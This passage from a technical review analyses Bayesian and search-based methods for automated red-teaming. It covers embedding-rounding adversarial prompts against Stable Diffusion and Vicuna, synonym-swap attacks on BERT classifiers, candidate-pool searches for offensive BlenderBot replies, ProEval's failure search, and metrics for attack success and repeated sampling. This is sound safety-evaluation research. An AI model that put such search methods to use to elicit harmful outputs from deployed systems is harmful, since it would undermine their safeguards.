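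On the mixed problems, the optimiser mattered most, mainly because the bandits did badly. BODi's kernel was significantly better than the other two, and Dreczkowski and colleagues suggest that it models interactions between inputs well. However, two of the four problems were the Ackley function with 50 yes-or-no inputs and a feature selection task where selecting every feature works well. Papenmeier and colleagues had found that on close equivalents of both, BODi's results depended on where the best input was. Some of its kernel's advantage may therefore come from the choice of problems.

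Trust regions helped on both kinds of problem, but they keep the tests close together, which could be a drawback for a red-teamer who wants many different failures. The best optimiser depended on the budget. On the discrete problems, checking all the neighbours of good inputs worked best at first, but a genetic algorithm overtook it as the number of tests grew.

Casmopolitan's kernel is a form of compound symmetry, which Carpintero Perez and colleagues ranked near the bottom for prediction. Yet in the experiments by Dreczkowski and colleagues, this kernel with a genetic algorithm and a trust region was one of the two best new combinations on the discrete problems. These results are compatible, because Dreczkowski and colleagues did not test any latent-variable or nested kernels, which might have done better still. Another possible explanation is that 200 tests are too few to learn which options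 are alike when there are many slots.

The problem most like a large prompt template was designing part of an antibody, a sequence of 11 positions with 20 possible amino acids in each. This gives about $2 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, 20 times as many as the template with ten slots. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts some that lower the score, uses no surrogate model but beat every form of Bayesian optimisation on this problem. A plain genetic algorithm did the same on another of the six problems, designing RNA sequences.

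## Red-teaming that searches word embeddings and picks the nearest token

Most of the benchmarks so far have a few options per slot, but an early red-teaming experiment used relaxation and rounding over a whole vocabulary. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) searched for short prompts that make a generative model misbehave in harmless ways, such as drawing the wrong kind of object or writing nonsense. Its target models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 for images and Vicuna 13B for text, are now old, but the experiment is still an unusually clear example of rounding in a search for unwanted behaviour.

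### From vectors to tokens

An *embedding* represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Maus and colleagues let the search choose any vector $e_i$ for each position $i$ in the prompt. Before each test, the software replaces that vector with the nearest token:

$$T(\mathbf{e})_i = \arg\min_{t \in A} \lVert g(t) - e_i \rVert,$$

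where $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $g(t)$ is the vector of token $t$. The target model then produces five outputs for the resulting prompt, and the score is an average over them.

The image prompts have four tokens with 768 coordinates each, so the search has 3,072 dimensions. The text prompts have six tokens with 128 coordinates each, or 768 dimensions. One-hot encoding the image prompts would take about 200,000 dimensions, because each of the four tokens is chosen from about 50,000.

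Unlike one-hot encoding, embeddings give the model information about which words are similar, although the vectors for the text task come from a small BERT model rather than Vicuna.

### Trust regions

In thousands of dimensions, almost every point is far from every tested point. The Gaussian process's predictions are then uncertain nearly everywhere, and an ordinary search uses its evaluations exploring. Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues proposed TuRBO in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019). It searches within a trust region, which is a box around the best point so far.

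With each coordinate scaled from 0 to 1, the box starts with sides of about 0.8. The sides double after three improvements in a row and halve after a long run of failures. If they shrink below 1/128, the search restarts elsewhere. To choose a test, TuRBO draws up to 5,000 candidates in the box and picks one by Thompson sampling. Each candidate copies most of its coordinates from the centre and changes only about 20, or about five of each token's 768 coordinates in the image task.

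By default, the box halves only after about as many consecutive failed tests as there are dimensions. Maus and colleagues report using the default settings, which would mean 3,072 failures in the image task. But they stop each image run after 1,000 queries without progress, or 3,000 in the hardest version, so on those settings the box never shrinks, and the search stays local mainly because each candidate changes so few coordinates. In the text task, the box could halve twice before a run ends.

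### Which point gets the score

Maus and colleagues define the problem as a search over the unrounded vectors $\mathbf{e}$, with the nearest-token step inside the function that calculates the score. This is rounding at evaluation if the software records each score at $\mathbf{e}$. Neither the paper nor the instructions for running the code in BrachioLab's *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* state outright that it does.

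The Gaussian process used by Maus and colleagues compares the vectors only after three neural network layers have reduced them to 64 numbers. The network might learn that some nearby points share a score, but its design does not guarantee this. Rounding in the kernel would guarantee it by replacing each vector with its nearest token's vector before the first layer, but Maus and colleagues do not test this.

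The recorded point also matters because it can become the centre of the trust region. Suppose the software records a score at the vector $\mathbf{a}$ of the tested token. A move $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from there brings the search closer to another token, with vector $\mathbf{b}$, only if

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a} \rVert} > \frac{\lVert \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a} \rVert}{2}.$$

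The nearest token changes only if the move covers half the distance to another token, measured in that token's direction, which random moves in 768 dimensions rarely do.

The paper's other search method, *Square Attack*, randomly changes about a tenth of the coordinates and keeps the change if the score improves. Maus and colleagues set its basic step to 0.1 per coordinate, a tenth of the average distance between tokens, so that average must be about 1. A step of this size moves each token's vector by about 0.9, but typically by only 0.03 towards or away from any particular token. The boundary where rounding would switch to a token at the average distance is 0.5 away. The method takes larger steps when recent scores are close together, which helps it escape flat regions.

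*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty. It swaps tokens directly instead of sampling randomly around the current vectors, because picking the nearest token "would often fail to return a new candidate".

A search that records the unrounded point can be centred close to a boundary, where a small step is enough to change the prompt. Rounding at evaluation may therefore get stuck less often here than rounding after the search, even though it records scores in the wrong place. With this method, though, TuRBO could count a lucky repeat as an improvement if the target model's outputs vary, because testing the same prompt again gives a slightly different average.

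### Tokens with small regions

Apart from this random variation, the score stays constant as long as every vector remains nearest to the same token. Each token therefore has a flat region around it. These regions differ in volume with word embeddings, whereas one-hot encoding makes them all equal.

For example, suppose that an embedding has only one coordinate, from 0 to 1, and that "river", "stream", "creek" and "piano" are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The boundaries are halfway between neighbours, so the regions are:

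| Token | Region | Share of random points |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0 to 0.15 | 15% |
| stream | 0.15 to 0.25 | 10% |
| creek | 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% |
| piano | 0.5 to 1 | 50% |

A random point is five times as likely to give "piano" as "stream". For a prompt with four positions, "piano" in all four is 5⁴ = 625 times as likely as "stream" in all four.

Tokens in crowded parts of a real embedding probably have small regions too, so the search may rarely propose them. This is an inference from the geometry, since Maus and colleagues do not report how often each token came up. The inference applies most directly to the 100 random points that start each run, because later candidates depend on the model and the position of the box.

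The harm may be limited if the target model responds to "stream" much as it does to "river", because testing one of them is then nearly as good as testing both. The harm is greater if a failure depends on one exact token, or if the aim is to count how many different prompts fail.

A yes-or-no judge would make the flat areas larger, because neighbouring tokens would often get the same score. Maus and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no score may give the search too little information.

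### What the search found

In the main image experiment, the goal was to make Stable Diffusion produce a chosen class of object, with 400 target classes and a budget of 5,000 queries for each. A run succeeded if an image classifier rated the target class as the most probable in at least three of the five images. TuRBO succeeded for 74 classes (18.5%) and Square Attack for 6 (1.5%).

Maus and colleagues also tried broader classes, such as any kind of wolf, and two harder versions of the task. One bans tokens related to the target class. The other keeps that ban and puts the search's tokens in front of a fixed prompt for something else.

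| Version | Target classes | Query budget | TuRBO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 400 ordinary | 5,000 | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Any tokens | 150 broad | 5,000 | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| No related tokens | 12 ordinary | 5,000 | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| No related tokens | 20 broad | 5,000 | 60.0% | 0% |
| No related tokens, before a fixed text | 12 ordinary | 10,000 | 25.0% | 0% |
| No related tokens, before a fixed text | 20 broad | 10,000 | 37.3% | 0% |

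Success rates are higher when related tokens are banned, but only because Maus and colleagues chose the classes for that test from those that had already succeeded in the first version. Most of these earlier successes were TuRBO's, so the choice probably favours TuRBO in the harder versions too.

As a second measure of how much the search missed, Maus and colleagues compared TuRBO's best prompt with two simple ones, the class name alone and a plain request for a picture of it. TuRBO beat both for 36.8% of the 400 classes. For the other 63%, at least one of the simple prompts did as well or better, even though the search could have used the class name. The nearest-token step could be partly responsible, but so could the 3,072 dimensions, the model or the budget.

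In the text experiment, Maus and colleagues searched for six tokens that make Vicuna's answer to a fixed request as improbable as possible according to another language model, GPT-2. They measured this improbability as *perplexity*, and high values often mean the answer is nonsense. They ran the search 20 times for each request, with up to 5,000 queries per run, and report that it often raised perplexity about tenfold.

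These results don't measure how much harm rounding does. TuRBO and Square Attack use the same nearest-token step, so the gap between them reflects other differences. Rounding may widen that gap by hurting Square Attack more, because its moves are random. The text experiment includes a search that draws tokens directly, but it draws them at random, without using earlier scores. A fair test would compare TuRBO with a search over real tokens that has the same kind of model and the same budget.

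### Later work on ordinary prompts

More recent research on finding useful prompts, rather than harmful ones, has tried several ways to address this problem. *MALBO* (2025) describes BOInG, a method that adds a penalty to the acquisition function to keep the search close to the vectors of real tokens. The penalty should reduce the mismatch between the chosen point and the tested prompt, but it also keeps the search away from the boundaries it has to cross. In *DRO-InstructZero* (2025), a language model turns the vector into a written instruction, so there is no nearest-token step. Different vectors could still produce the same instruction, which would leave flat regions.

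*BayesPO* (2026) samples tokens directly, on the grounds that relaxations "introduce a mismatch when projected back to tokens". Its sampler found suitable prompts on two small tasks, which shows that direct sampling can work but not how much the mismatch harms methods that use relaxations.

Two papers come closer to a comparison because they search the same list of 5,014 prompts for solving mathematics problems. In *BoLT*, Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy on 500 problems with each prompt, then adapted TuRBO to search the list directly by replacing its box-shaped search region with the prompts nearest to the best one so far. In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) let TuRBO and other methods propose any point in the embedding space, then tested the nearest prompt on the list. They point out that testing the nearest prompt instead of the proposed point may limit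 the progress of each step.

Both papers report the natural logarithm of the accuracy gap between the best prompt found and the best on the list, so lower is better. After 200 steps, the direct version of TuRBO averaged between about −10 and −15, depending on the size of the embedding. With the nearest-prompt step, TuRBO did not get below −10.

Accuracy on 500 problems changes in steps of 0.002, and the natural logarithm of 0.002 is −6.2. Any run with a value below −6.2 must have found the best prompt, for which Chew and colleagues record a value of −18.4. Their averages imply that the direct version found this prompt in two of five runs at three embedding sizes and in four of five at the fourth.

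Rounding could have caused the difference, but the papers also used different kernels, acquisition functions and numbers of starting prompts. Suwandi and Yin report that their own method, GRAPE, averaged −13.9 with the smallest embedding, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 across ten runs. These figures are hard to explain if every run either finds the best prompt or stays above −6.2, so Suwandi and Yin may have calculated the gap differently. If the figures are right, a search can use the nearest-prompt step and still do very well.

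Suwandi and Yin also varied GRAPE's step size. If rounding often returns the same prompt, small steps should be especially wasteful. Making the steps a tenth as long worsened the result on the smallest embedding from −13.9 to −10.6. But the same reduction also increased the number of queries needed from 216 to 392 on a task where GRAPE changes the pixels of an image and doesn't have to round to a list. Small steps therefore slow GRAPE down even without rounding, so the experiment cannot show how much rounding contributed to the worse result on the embedding.

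## Red-teaming that scores only real inputs

A search does not need relaxation or rounding if it calculates the acquisition function only for inputs it could send. This is easy with 72 prompts, but with ordinary text the search has to narrow the candidates to a manageable number. Three Bayesian systems search for failures in real target models this way. They always pick a real input, but they can still miss a failure if it is not among the candidates or if the Gaussian process wrongly estimates how similar inputs are.

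### Swapping one word at a time

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, test the robustness of classifiers for text and proteins. They start from a text that the classifier labels correctly and replace words with near-synonyms until the label is wrong. If $y$ is the right label and $c_{y'}(u)$ is the classifier's numerical output for label $y'$, the score is

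$$f(u) = \max_{y' \neq y} c_{y'}(u) - c_y(u),$$

and an input counts as a failure if the score is at least 0. The search therefore needs the classifier's numerical outputs as well as its final label. In return, it can learn from texts that come close to fooling the classifier.

Each word has a list of permitted substitutes. If ten words in a text have five options each, counting the original word, the text has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible versions. Most earlier methods are greedy. They rank the words by importance once, then work down the ranking and change each word at most once. In this example, a greedy method can try at most 41 versions, the original plus four alternatives for each of the ten words.

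The new method, called the Blockwise Bayesian Attack, can reach all 9.8 million. Its kernel has one length-scale $\beta_i$ per word position:

$$k(u, u') = s^2 \prod_i \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[u_i \neq u'_i]}{\beta_i}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u_i \neq u'_i]$ is 1 if the words at position $i$ differ and 0 if they match. At valid inputs, this is the same as one-hot encoding with a shared length-scale for each slot. It cannot group similar words within a slot, but that probably matters less here because every list already consists of near-synonyms. Fitting the length-scales shows which positions affect the classifier most, and the estimates change as results come in, whereas a greedy method fixes its ranking at the start.

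The search works on blocks of 40 words, or 20 amino acids in a protein, starting with the block that seems most important. In each block, it first tests some random versions. It then calculates the expected improvement of every version that differs from the best one so far by a single word in that block. From the top 100 it picks four to test, favouring versions whose scores are only weakly correlated under the Gaussian process. It skips versions it has already tested, so it cannot get stuck repeating one. Once the classifier makes a mistake, a second search tries to undo unnecessary changes.

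A block of 40 words with five options each has only 160 one-word changes, so rating them all takes almost no time. But because the search changes one word at a time, it may miss a failure that needs two changes at once if neither raises the score alone. The random versions at the start of each block give it some chance of finding such a failure.

Lee and colleagues ran each comparison on 500 texts or proteins and gave both methods the same lists of substitutes. PWWS and TextFooler are greedy methods. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

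| Target model and data | Greedy method | Greedy result | Blockwise Bayesian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, news topics | PWWS | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| BERT-base, news topics | TextFooler | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
| BERT-large, restaurant reviews | PWWS | 75.1% (1,206) | 94.7% (657) |
| BERT-large, restaurant reviews | TextFooler | 68.8% (924) | 93.9% (548) |
| LSTM, enzymes and other proteins | TextFooler | 83.8% (619) | 99.8% (285) |

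The query averages include texts on which a method failed, which could make a weaker method look slower than it is. On the 262 news texts that both PWWS and the Bayesian method solved, PWWS still averaged 311 queries and the Bayesian method 154.

Block length also mattered. On a protein task, raising it from 2 to 80 positions cut the average number of queries before the final clean-up from 186 to 57, but the altered proteins differed from the originals in 25% of their positions instead of 3.5%.

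None of these comparisons includes a relaxed search, so they do not show how much the method gains by avoiding rounding. They do show that the choice of substitute words limits its success. Against the same BERT-base news classifier, the method succeeded on 77.4% of texts with substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms, and on 96.0% with substitutes from word embeddings. With HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into small units, it succeeded on only 70.8%, despite using an average of 5,176 queries.

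Results on film reviews suggest that the substitute lists limit the success rate. With HowNet's substitutes, the Bayesian method and a particle swarm, which is a non-greedy search, had identical success rates on each of three target models (91.3%, 90.9% and 94.4%), although the swarm used 14 to 16 times as many queries. Most likely, both methods found a failure for nearly every review where HowNet's substitutes can produce one.

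Longer lists of substitute words would reach more failures, but they would also include words that change the meaning. One successful attack changed "the best massage" to "the allright massaging", and the classifier then labelled the review negative, which is hardly a mistake given that the edit had weakened the praise.

### Choosing from a pool of sentences

A chatbot has to cope with any message, so red-teamers want more than small variations on one text. Lee was also lead author of the 2023 paper on red-teaming BlenderBot-3B. In that paper, Lee and colleagues search a *candidate pool*, a finite list of real messages. Some of their pools come from collections of human conversations. To build the largest pool, they had the language model Bloom continue a list of questions to ask someone, and kept a million different results.

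The software turns each message into a sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and compares the vectors with a Matérn kernel. The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, which would make similarity grow with distance. The experiments use BoTorch's standard Gaussian process, which should not have this error.

Maus and colleagues' search for misleading prompts also used embeddings, but it could propose any vector and then had to find the nearest token. Here, the search considers only the vectors of messages in the pool, so each score belongs to the exact point that the acquisition function rated. It also excludes messages it has already tested.

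To find many different failures, Lee and colleagues change expected improvement in two ways. First, they subtract a penalty for similarity to earlier failures:

$$L(u) = f(u) - \gamma\, g(u).$$

Here $g(u)$ is the *Self-BLEU* of $u$ and the failures found so far, a measure of how many short word sequences the texts share. Computing $g$ doesn't require querying the target model, so the penalty lowers the predicted mean by $\gamma\, g(u)$ and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The weight $\gamma$ rises by 1% whenever the failures become too similar and falls when they are varied enough.

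Second, they cap past scores at 0, the failure threshold, when they calculate the score a new message has to beat. Suppose the worst reply so far scored 0.9 and the model predicts 0.3 for a new message, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring the penalty, ordinary expected improvement is less than 0.0001, because the message is very unlikely to beat 0.9. With the cap, the message only has to beat 0, and its expected improvement is 0.31. A probable failure is then worth testing even if it would not be the worst one.

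A second version of the method also edits messages, replacing up to three words in each. A language model suggests up to 40 replacements for each word, and the software keeps only those with the same part of speech. One Gaussian process predicts how bad each message in the pool could become after editing, and another predicts the scores of the edited versions. The search makes one replacement at a time, choosing the best at each step.

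For a 20-word message, the search rates at most 2,400 versions, although there could be about 73 million with exactly three replacements. It may therefore miss the best combination, but every version it rates is a real text.

With the Bloom pool and 20,000 queries, the results against BlenderBot-3B were:

| Method | Failure rate | Self-BLEU of the failures (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8% | 51.6 |
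| Pool search | 10.3% | 50.8 |
| Pool search with editing | 39.1% | 48.6 |

The paper's target models, including BlenderBot-3B and two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, are all very old now. These failure rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

### Testing whether the pool runs out

Editing nearly quadrupled the failure rate on the Bloom pool. One explanation is that the pool contains too few failures. Multiplying the failure rate of random choice by the pool's size tests this by estimating how many failures the pool contains. For Bloom, the estimate is 0.8% of a million, or about 8,000. The table compares this estimate with the number of failures each method found in BlenderBot-3B with 20,000 queries.

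| Pool | Messages | Estimated failures in pool | Found by pool search | Found with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1,300 | 900 | 8,800 |
| DailyDialog | 72,000 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 7,600 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 8,300 |
| Bloom | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 2,100 | 7,800 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 15,900 | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| OPT-66B | 500,000 | 21,000 | 2,300 | 14,200 |

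Coverage clearly limited the search on the first three pools. On ConvAI2, a perfect pool search would have found about 1,300 failures, a rate of 6.4%. The actual search found about two-thirds of these, while the search with editing found nearly seven times as many failures as the whole pool contains. Two simpler methods, which use a language model to write new messages, also exceeded 6.4%, reaching 13.1% and 16.4%, but they had first queried the target model with the entire pool.

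The Bloom result does not show the same thing, because pool search missed three-quarters of the failures in the Bloom pool, which contained about as many as the search with editing found. A better model of which messages cause failures could have raised the pool search's rate to about 40% without any editing. A better model could also have found more failures in the OPT-66B pool, where pool search found only about a tenth of them.

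Editing must therefore also help in some other way. It can put a word that provoked one bad reply into many other messages. It may also exploit the judge, a classifier that reads the message and the reply together. A more offensive message could raise the score even if the reply stays much the same.

Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the messages themselves had to be inoffensive, according to the same classifier. Both versions of the method used the classifier's rating of each message as an extra input. On the Bloom pool, the failure rate fell from 41.2% to 15.6% with editing and from 12.4% to 6.4% with pool search, so a large part of the original gain involved offensive messages. On ConvAI2, the search with editing still found about 4,200 failures, while the inoffensive part of the pool contained at most about 930, so the conclusion that this pool was too small still holds.

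### Searching for the whole failure set

ProEval, the Google DeepMind framework, aims at the failure set itself instead of modifying a rule for finding the maximum. Its acquisition function is

$$a(u) = \begin{cases}\sigma^2(u) & \text{if } \mu(u) + \beta\,\sigma(u) \ge \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold for failure and $\beta$ controls how doubtful a candidate may be. Among the inputs that seem likely enough to fail, the search picks the one it is least sure about.

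With a threshold of 0.5 and $\beta = 0$, a question with a predicted score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a value of 0.01. A question with a predicted score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.09, so the search ranks it higher. A third question, with a predicted score of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, gets 0 because its predicted score is below the threshold. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would be just enough for it to qualify, and its value of 0.16 would make it the first choice.

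This rule suits ProEval's yes-or-no scores. After the first failure, the best score is 1, the maximum, so no later input can improve on it. Expected improvement would be a poor guide to further failures.

Huang and colleagues search for failures with a Gaussian process that starts from earlier evaluation results and compares questions by their embeddings. One version uses the embeddings as they are, and another passes them through a small neural network trained on the earlier results. The extra training did not help much. When the search chose from a fixed pool, it found slightly more failures on both kinds of question using the embeddings as they were.

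ProEval uses a language model to write questions that are not in the pool. The search selects pool questions that are likely to cause failures, gives them to Gemini 3 Pro as examples, and asks for a harder question of the same kind. Another version also assigns a topic, which it chooses with a bandit algorithm.

The table shows the results against Gemini 2.5 Flash with untrained embeddings and 100 tests per run. The diversity score combines how evenly the failures are spread over topics with how far apart their embeddings are. Its formula limits it to a maximum of 0.75.

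| Method | Implicit reasoning: failure rate | Diversity | School mathematics: failure rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool search | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions without examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New questions from selected examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
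| New questions from selected examples, with a topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The most informative comparison is between random and selected examples, because the instructions to Gemini 3 Pro are otherwise the same. Choosing the examples with the Gaussian process raised the failure rate from 6.3% to 27.7% in mathematics and from 22.3% to 40.3% in implicit reasoning. The failures found by pool search were slightly less varied than those found by random choice, and writing new questions largely solved this.

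Assigning topics did not always help. On implicit reasoning, it gave a lower failure rate than asking for questions without examples. That baseline is oddly high, though, given that Gemma 3 27B, a weaker target model, failed on only 20.5% of questions written without examples in the same set-up.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other target models, the strongest of which was GPT-5. When new questions were generated from selected examples, GPT-5 failed 15.4% of those on implicit reasoning and 20.5% of those in mathematics. When they were generated without examples, the rates were 5.1% and 3.2%.

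### Tests that a language model writes

When ProEval generates questions, it reintroduces a mismatch like the one caused by rounding after the search. The acquisition function scores the examples, but the target model receives a new question that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. That question may have a much lower acquisition value than the examples, or may not be likely to make the target model fail.

This mismatch probably does less harm than rounding. ProEval records the score at the new question, so the Gaussian process learns from the right input. Gemini 3 Pro's output is also somewhat random, so the same examples usually lead to different questions, whereas a rounding rule returns the same prompt every time. ProEval could remove most of the mismatch by generating several questions and testing the one with the highest acquisition value.

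Which failures the search can find now depends on the language model that writes the questions. When GPT-5 wrote them, the version with topics made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail on 41.5% of implicit reasoning questions, compared with 26.3% when Gemma 3 27B wrote them. Stronger models did not always write more successful questions, since Gemini 3 Pro's caused failures only 26.0% of the time.

A red-teamer can send any generated question, but it may not be a sensible test. One of the mathematics questions that Huang and colleagues list as failures gives Peter's age as 40 and asks for Quinton's. One condition makes Quinton 25½ and another makes him 13⅓. No answer is correct, so a "failure" on this question doesn't measure the target model's mathematical ability. The researchers checked 80 generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro itself answered 10% incorrectly.

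### Similar texts with different replies

With both sentence pools and generated questions, the search relies on embeddings to measure how similar texts are. Embeddings reflect how people use language, so a particular target model may respond differently to texts with similar embeddings. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, BlenderBot-3B is asked what it would bring to a desert island and replies that it would bring food and water. When "bring" is changed to "grab", it says it would grab a gun and go to the nearest town.

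The two messages would probably have almost the same embedding. Suppose the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.98, the prior mean is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 0.5. If the first reply scored −0.8, the model predicts −0.78 for the second message with a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold of 0 is then almost eight standard deviations away, so the search would be unlikely to test the second message.

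A shorter length-scale would leave more uncertainty but make each test less informative, as it would for relaxed points on either side of a rounding boundary. Here, though, the two messages have their own vectors and scores, so testing the second would correct the prediction.

Results on the OPT-66B pool suggest that embeddings can leave out information that helps find failures. Pool search with embeddings alone had a failure rate of 11.4%, while sending the 20,000 messages that the classifier rated most offensive, with no learning, gave 41.5%. When Lee and colleagues added this rating to the embedding as one more coordinate, pool search reached 52.5%. Some of this gain may come from a looser diversity requirement, since the failures also became more alike (Self-BLEU rose from 44.3 to 51.0). On the other five pools, the extra coordinate raised the failure rate by between 0.2 and 7.3 percentage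 points.

Huang and colleagues have an alternative to embeddings for cases where several other models have already answered the same questions. The software can calculate directly from those answers which questions the models tend to fail together. Unlike a Matérn kernel on embeddings, this method can also represent negative correlations, where models that fail one question tend to pass another.

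They tested both approaches on the related task of estimating Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall error rate from 1% of the questions. Similarities based on other models' results gave smaller errors than untrained embeddings on all nine benchmarks. On the implicit reasoning benchmark, the estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points with those similarities and 12.8 with untrained embeddings. With 50 questions from the same benchmark, the error ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 points depending on which of four embedding models they used.

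These experiments measure average error rates, so the advantage may be smaller when the aim is to find individual failures. Using other models' results also requires those models to have answered every candidate question. They won't have answered newly written questions, so this approach would again confine the search to a fixed pool.

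## How search errors show up in reported failure counts

Red-teamers usually report a failure rate, sometimes with a score for how varied the failures are. Rounding or encoding errors can make these numbers worse, leave them unchanged or even improve them, depending on what the red-teamer counts.

### Three goals

A red-teamer may want the single worst input, many distinct failures, or an estimate of how common failures are. For autonomous systems, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

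Search errors often do little harm to the first goal. If the search misses the worst prompt but finds one nearly as bad, the red-teamer still knows roughly how badly the model can behave.

Repeated tests matter more for the second goal, because each one uses a query that might have found another failure. Even without rounding, searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

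An estimate of how common failures are depends on how often the search draws each input, so even a small rounding error can bias it. Suppose half of the prompts with no worked examples fail, and 10% of all others do. If the number of examples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, the true failure rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.1 \approx 16.7\%.$$

With random draws from the relaxed range of 0 to 5, inputs with zero examples are drawn only a tenth of the time, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each result by the intended probability of its input divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn. Here, results with zero or five examples get a weight of 5/3 and the others 5/6. This correction needs every input to have a known, non-zero chance of being drawn, so it doesn't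 work for a search that always tests the input with the highest expected improvement, which gives most inputs no chance.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends estimating the probability of failure, because a method that does this well also finds individual failures and the most likely failure.

### Repeats and the success rate

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of tests that produce a failure. Suppose a red-teamer runs 100 tests on a target model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Fifty tests produce failures, but 40 of those repeat inputs that had already failed. The success rate is 50%, but the search has found only 10 distinct failures. Another search that tests 100 different inputs and finds 20 failures has a success rate of 20%, despite finding twice as many distinct failures.

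Success counts can also hide a narrow search that never repeats itself exactly. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, built attacks by combining a harmful request with a tactic for getting the target model to comply. Their software blocks any combination that has already succeeded. They ran 10,000 tests with each method against Llama-3-70B:

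| Search | Successful attacks | Distinct requests | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 876 | 864 | 876 |
| Learning, with more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 |
| Learning, with more exploitation | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 |

The search with more exploitation had almost three times as many successes as the one with more exploration and used twice as many tactics, but its successes covered 20% fewer requests. A developer who wants to know which topics the model handles badly might prefer more exploration, while one who wants to train the model to resist many tactics might prefer more exploitation.

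### When a prompt fails only some of the time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may fail on one test and not on the next. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that a single test can only estimate it as 0 or 1. Repeating a prompt is then no longer a waste, because more tests give a better estimate.

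Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, call this probability an attack's *discoverability*. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and tested each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked much more often. With 50 repeats, the standard error of each attack's success rate is at most 7 percentage points.

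An average success rate hides these differences. If every attack in one set works 10% of the time, and in another set 10% of the attacks always work and the rest never do, both sets average 10%. With five tries per attack, about 41% of the first set would succeed at least once, but only 10% of the second.

Freenor and colleagues then used pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates to show a language model how to write better ones. This worked better than using pairs whose outcomes differed on a single try. But the repeated measurements took 50 times as many tests, so the result does not show that repeats are the best use of a fixed budget. The researchers note that every repeat leaves room for one fewer new attack.

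A red-teamer finds more failing prompts by testing each prompt more times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, first 5 times each and then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. A prompt with failure probability $p$ passes all $N$ tests with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1%, the prompt passes all 5 tests 95% of the time and all 150 tests 22% of the time.

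To avoid repeating every prompt 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater looked for ways to choose which ones to repeat. They ranked each prompt that had passed all five initial tests by its similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed. The top 10% contained 24% of the failures that the longer run revealed. Similarity between embeddings can therefore help decide which prompts to repeat, as well as which new ones to try.

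### How long a search keeps repeating itself

A Gaussian process with noise becomes more certain about a prompt with each repeat. If the prompt's score has prior variance $s^2$ and each test has noise variance $\sigma_0^2$, then after $n$ tests of that prompt alone, the variance is

$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{s^2 \sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + n s^2}.$$

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.3 and the noise variance is 0.25, which is correct for a prompt that fails half the time. The standard deviation falls to 0.26 after one test, 0.14 after ten and 0.07 after fifty. If this prompt has the highest predicted score, and the search measures improvement against that prediction, its expected improvement is about $0.4\,\sigma_n$, where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation after $n$ tests. If the best untested prompt has an expected improvement of 0.03, the search tests the first prompt 42 times before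 moving on. It would move on sooner if the early failures were flukes, because repeated tests would lower the predicted score.

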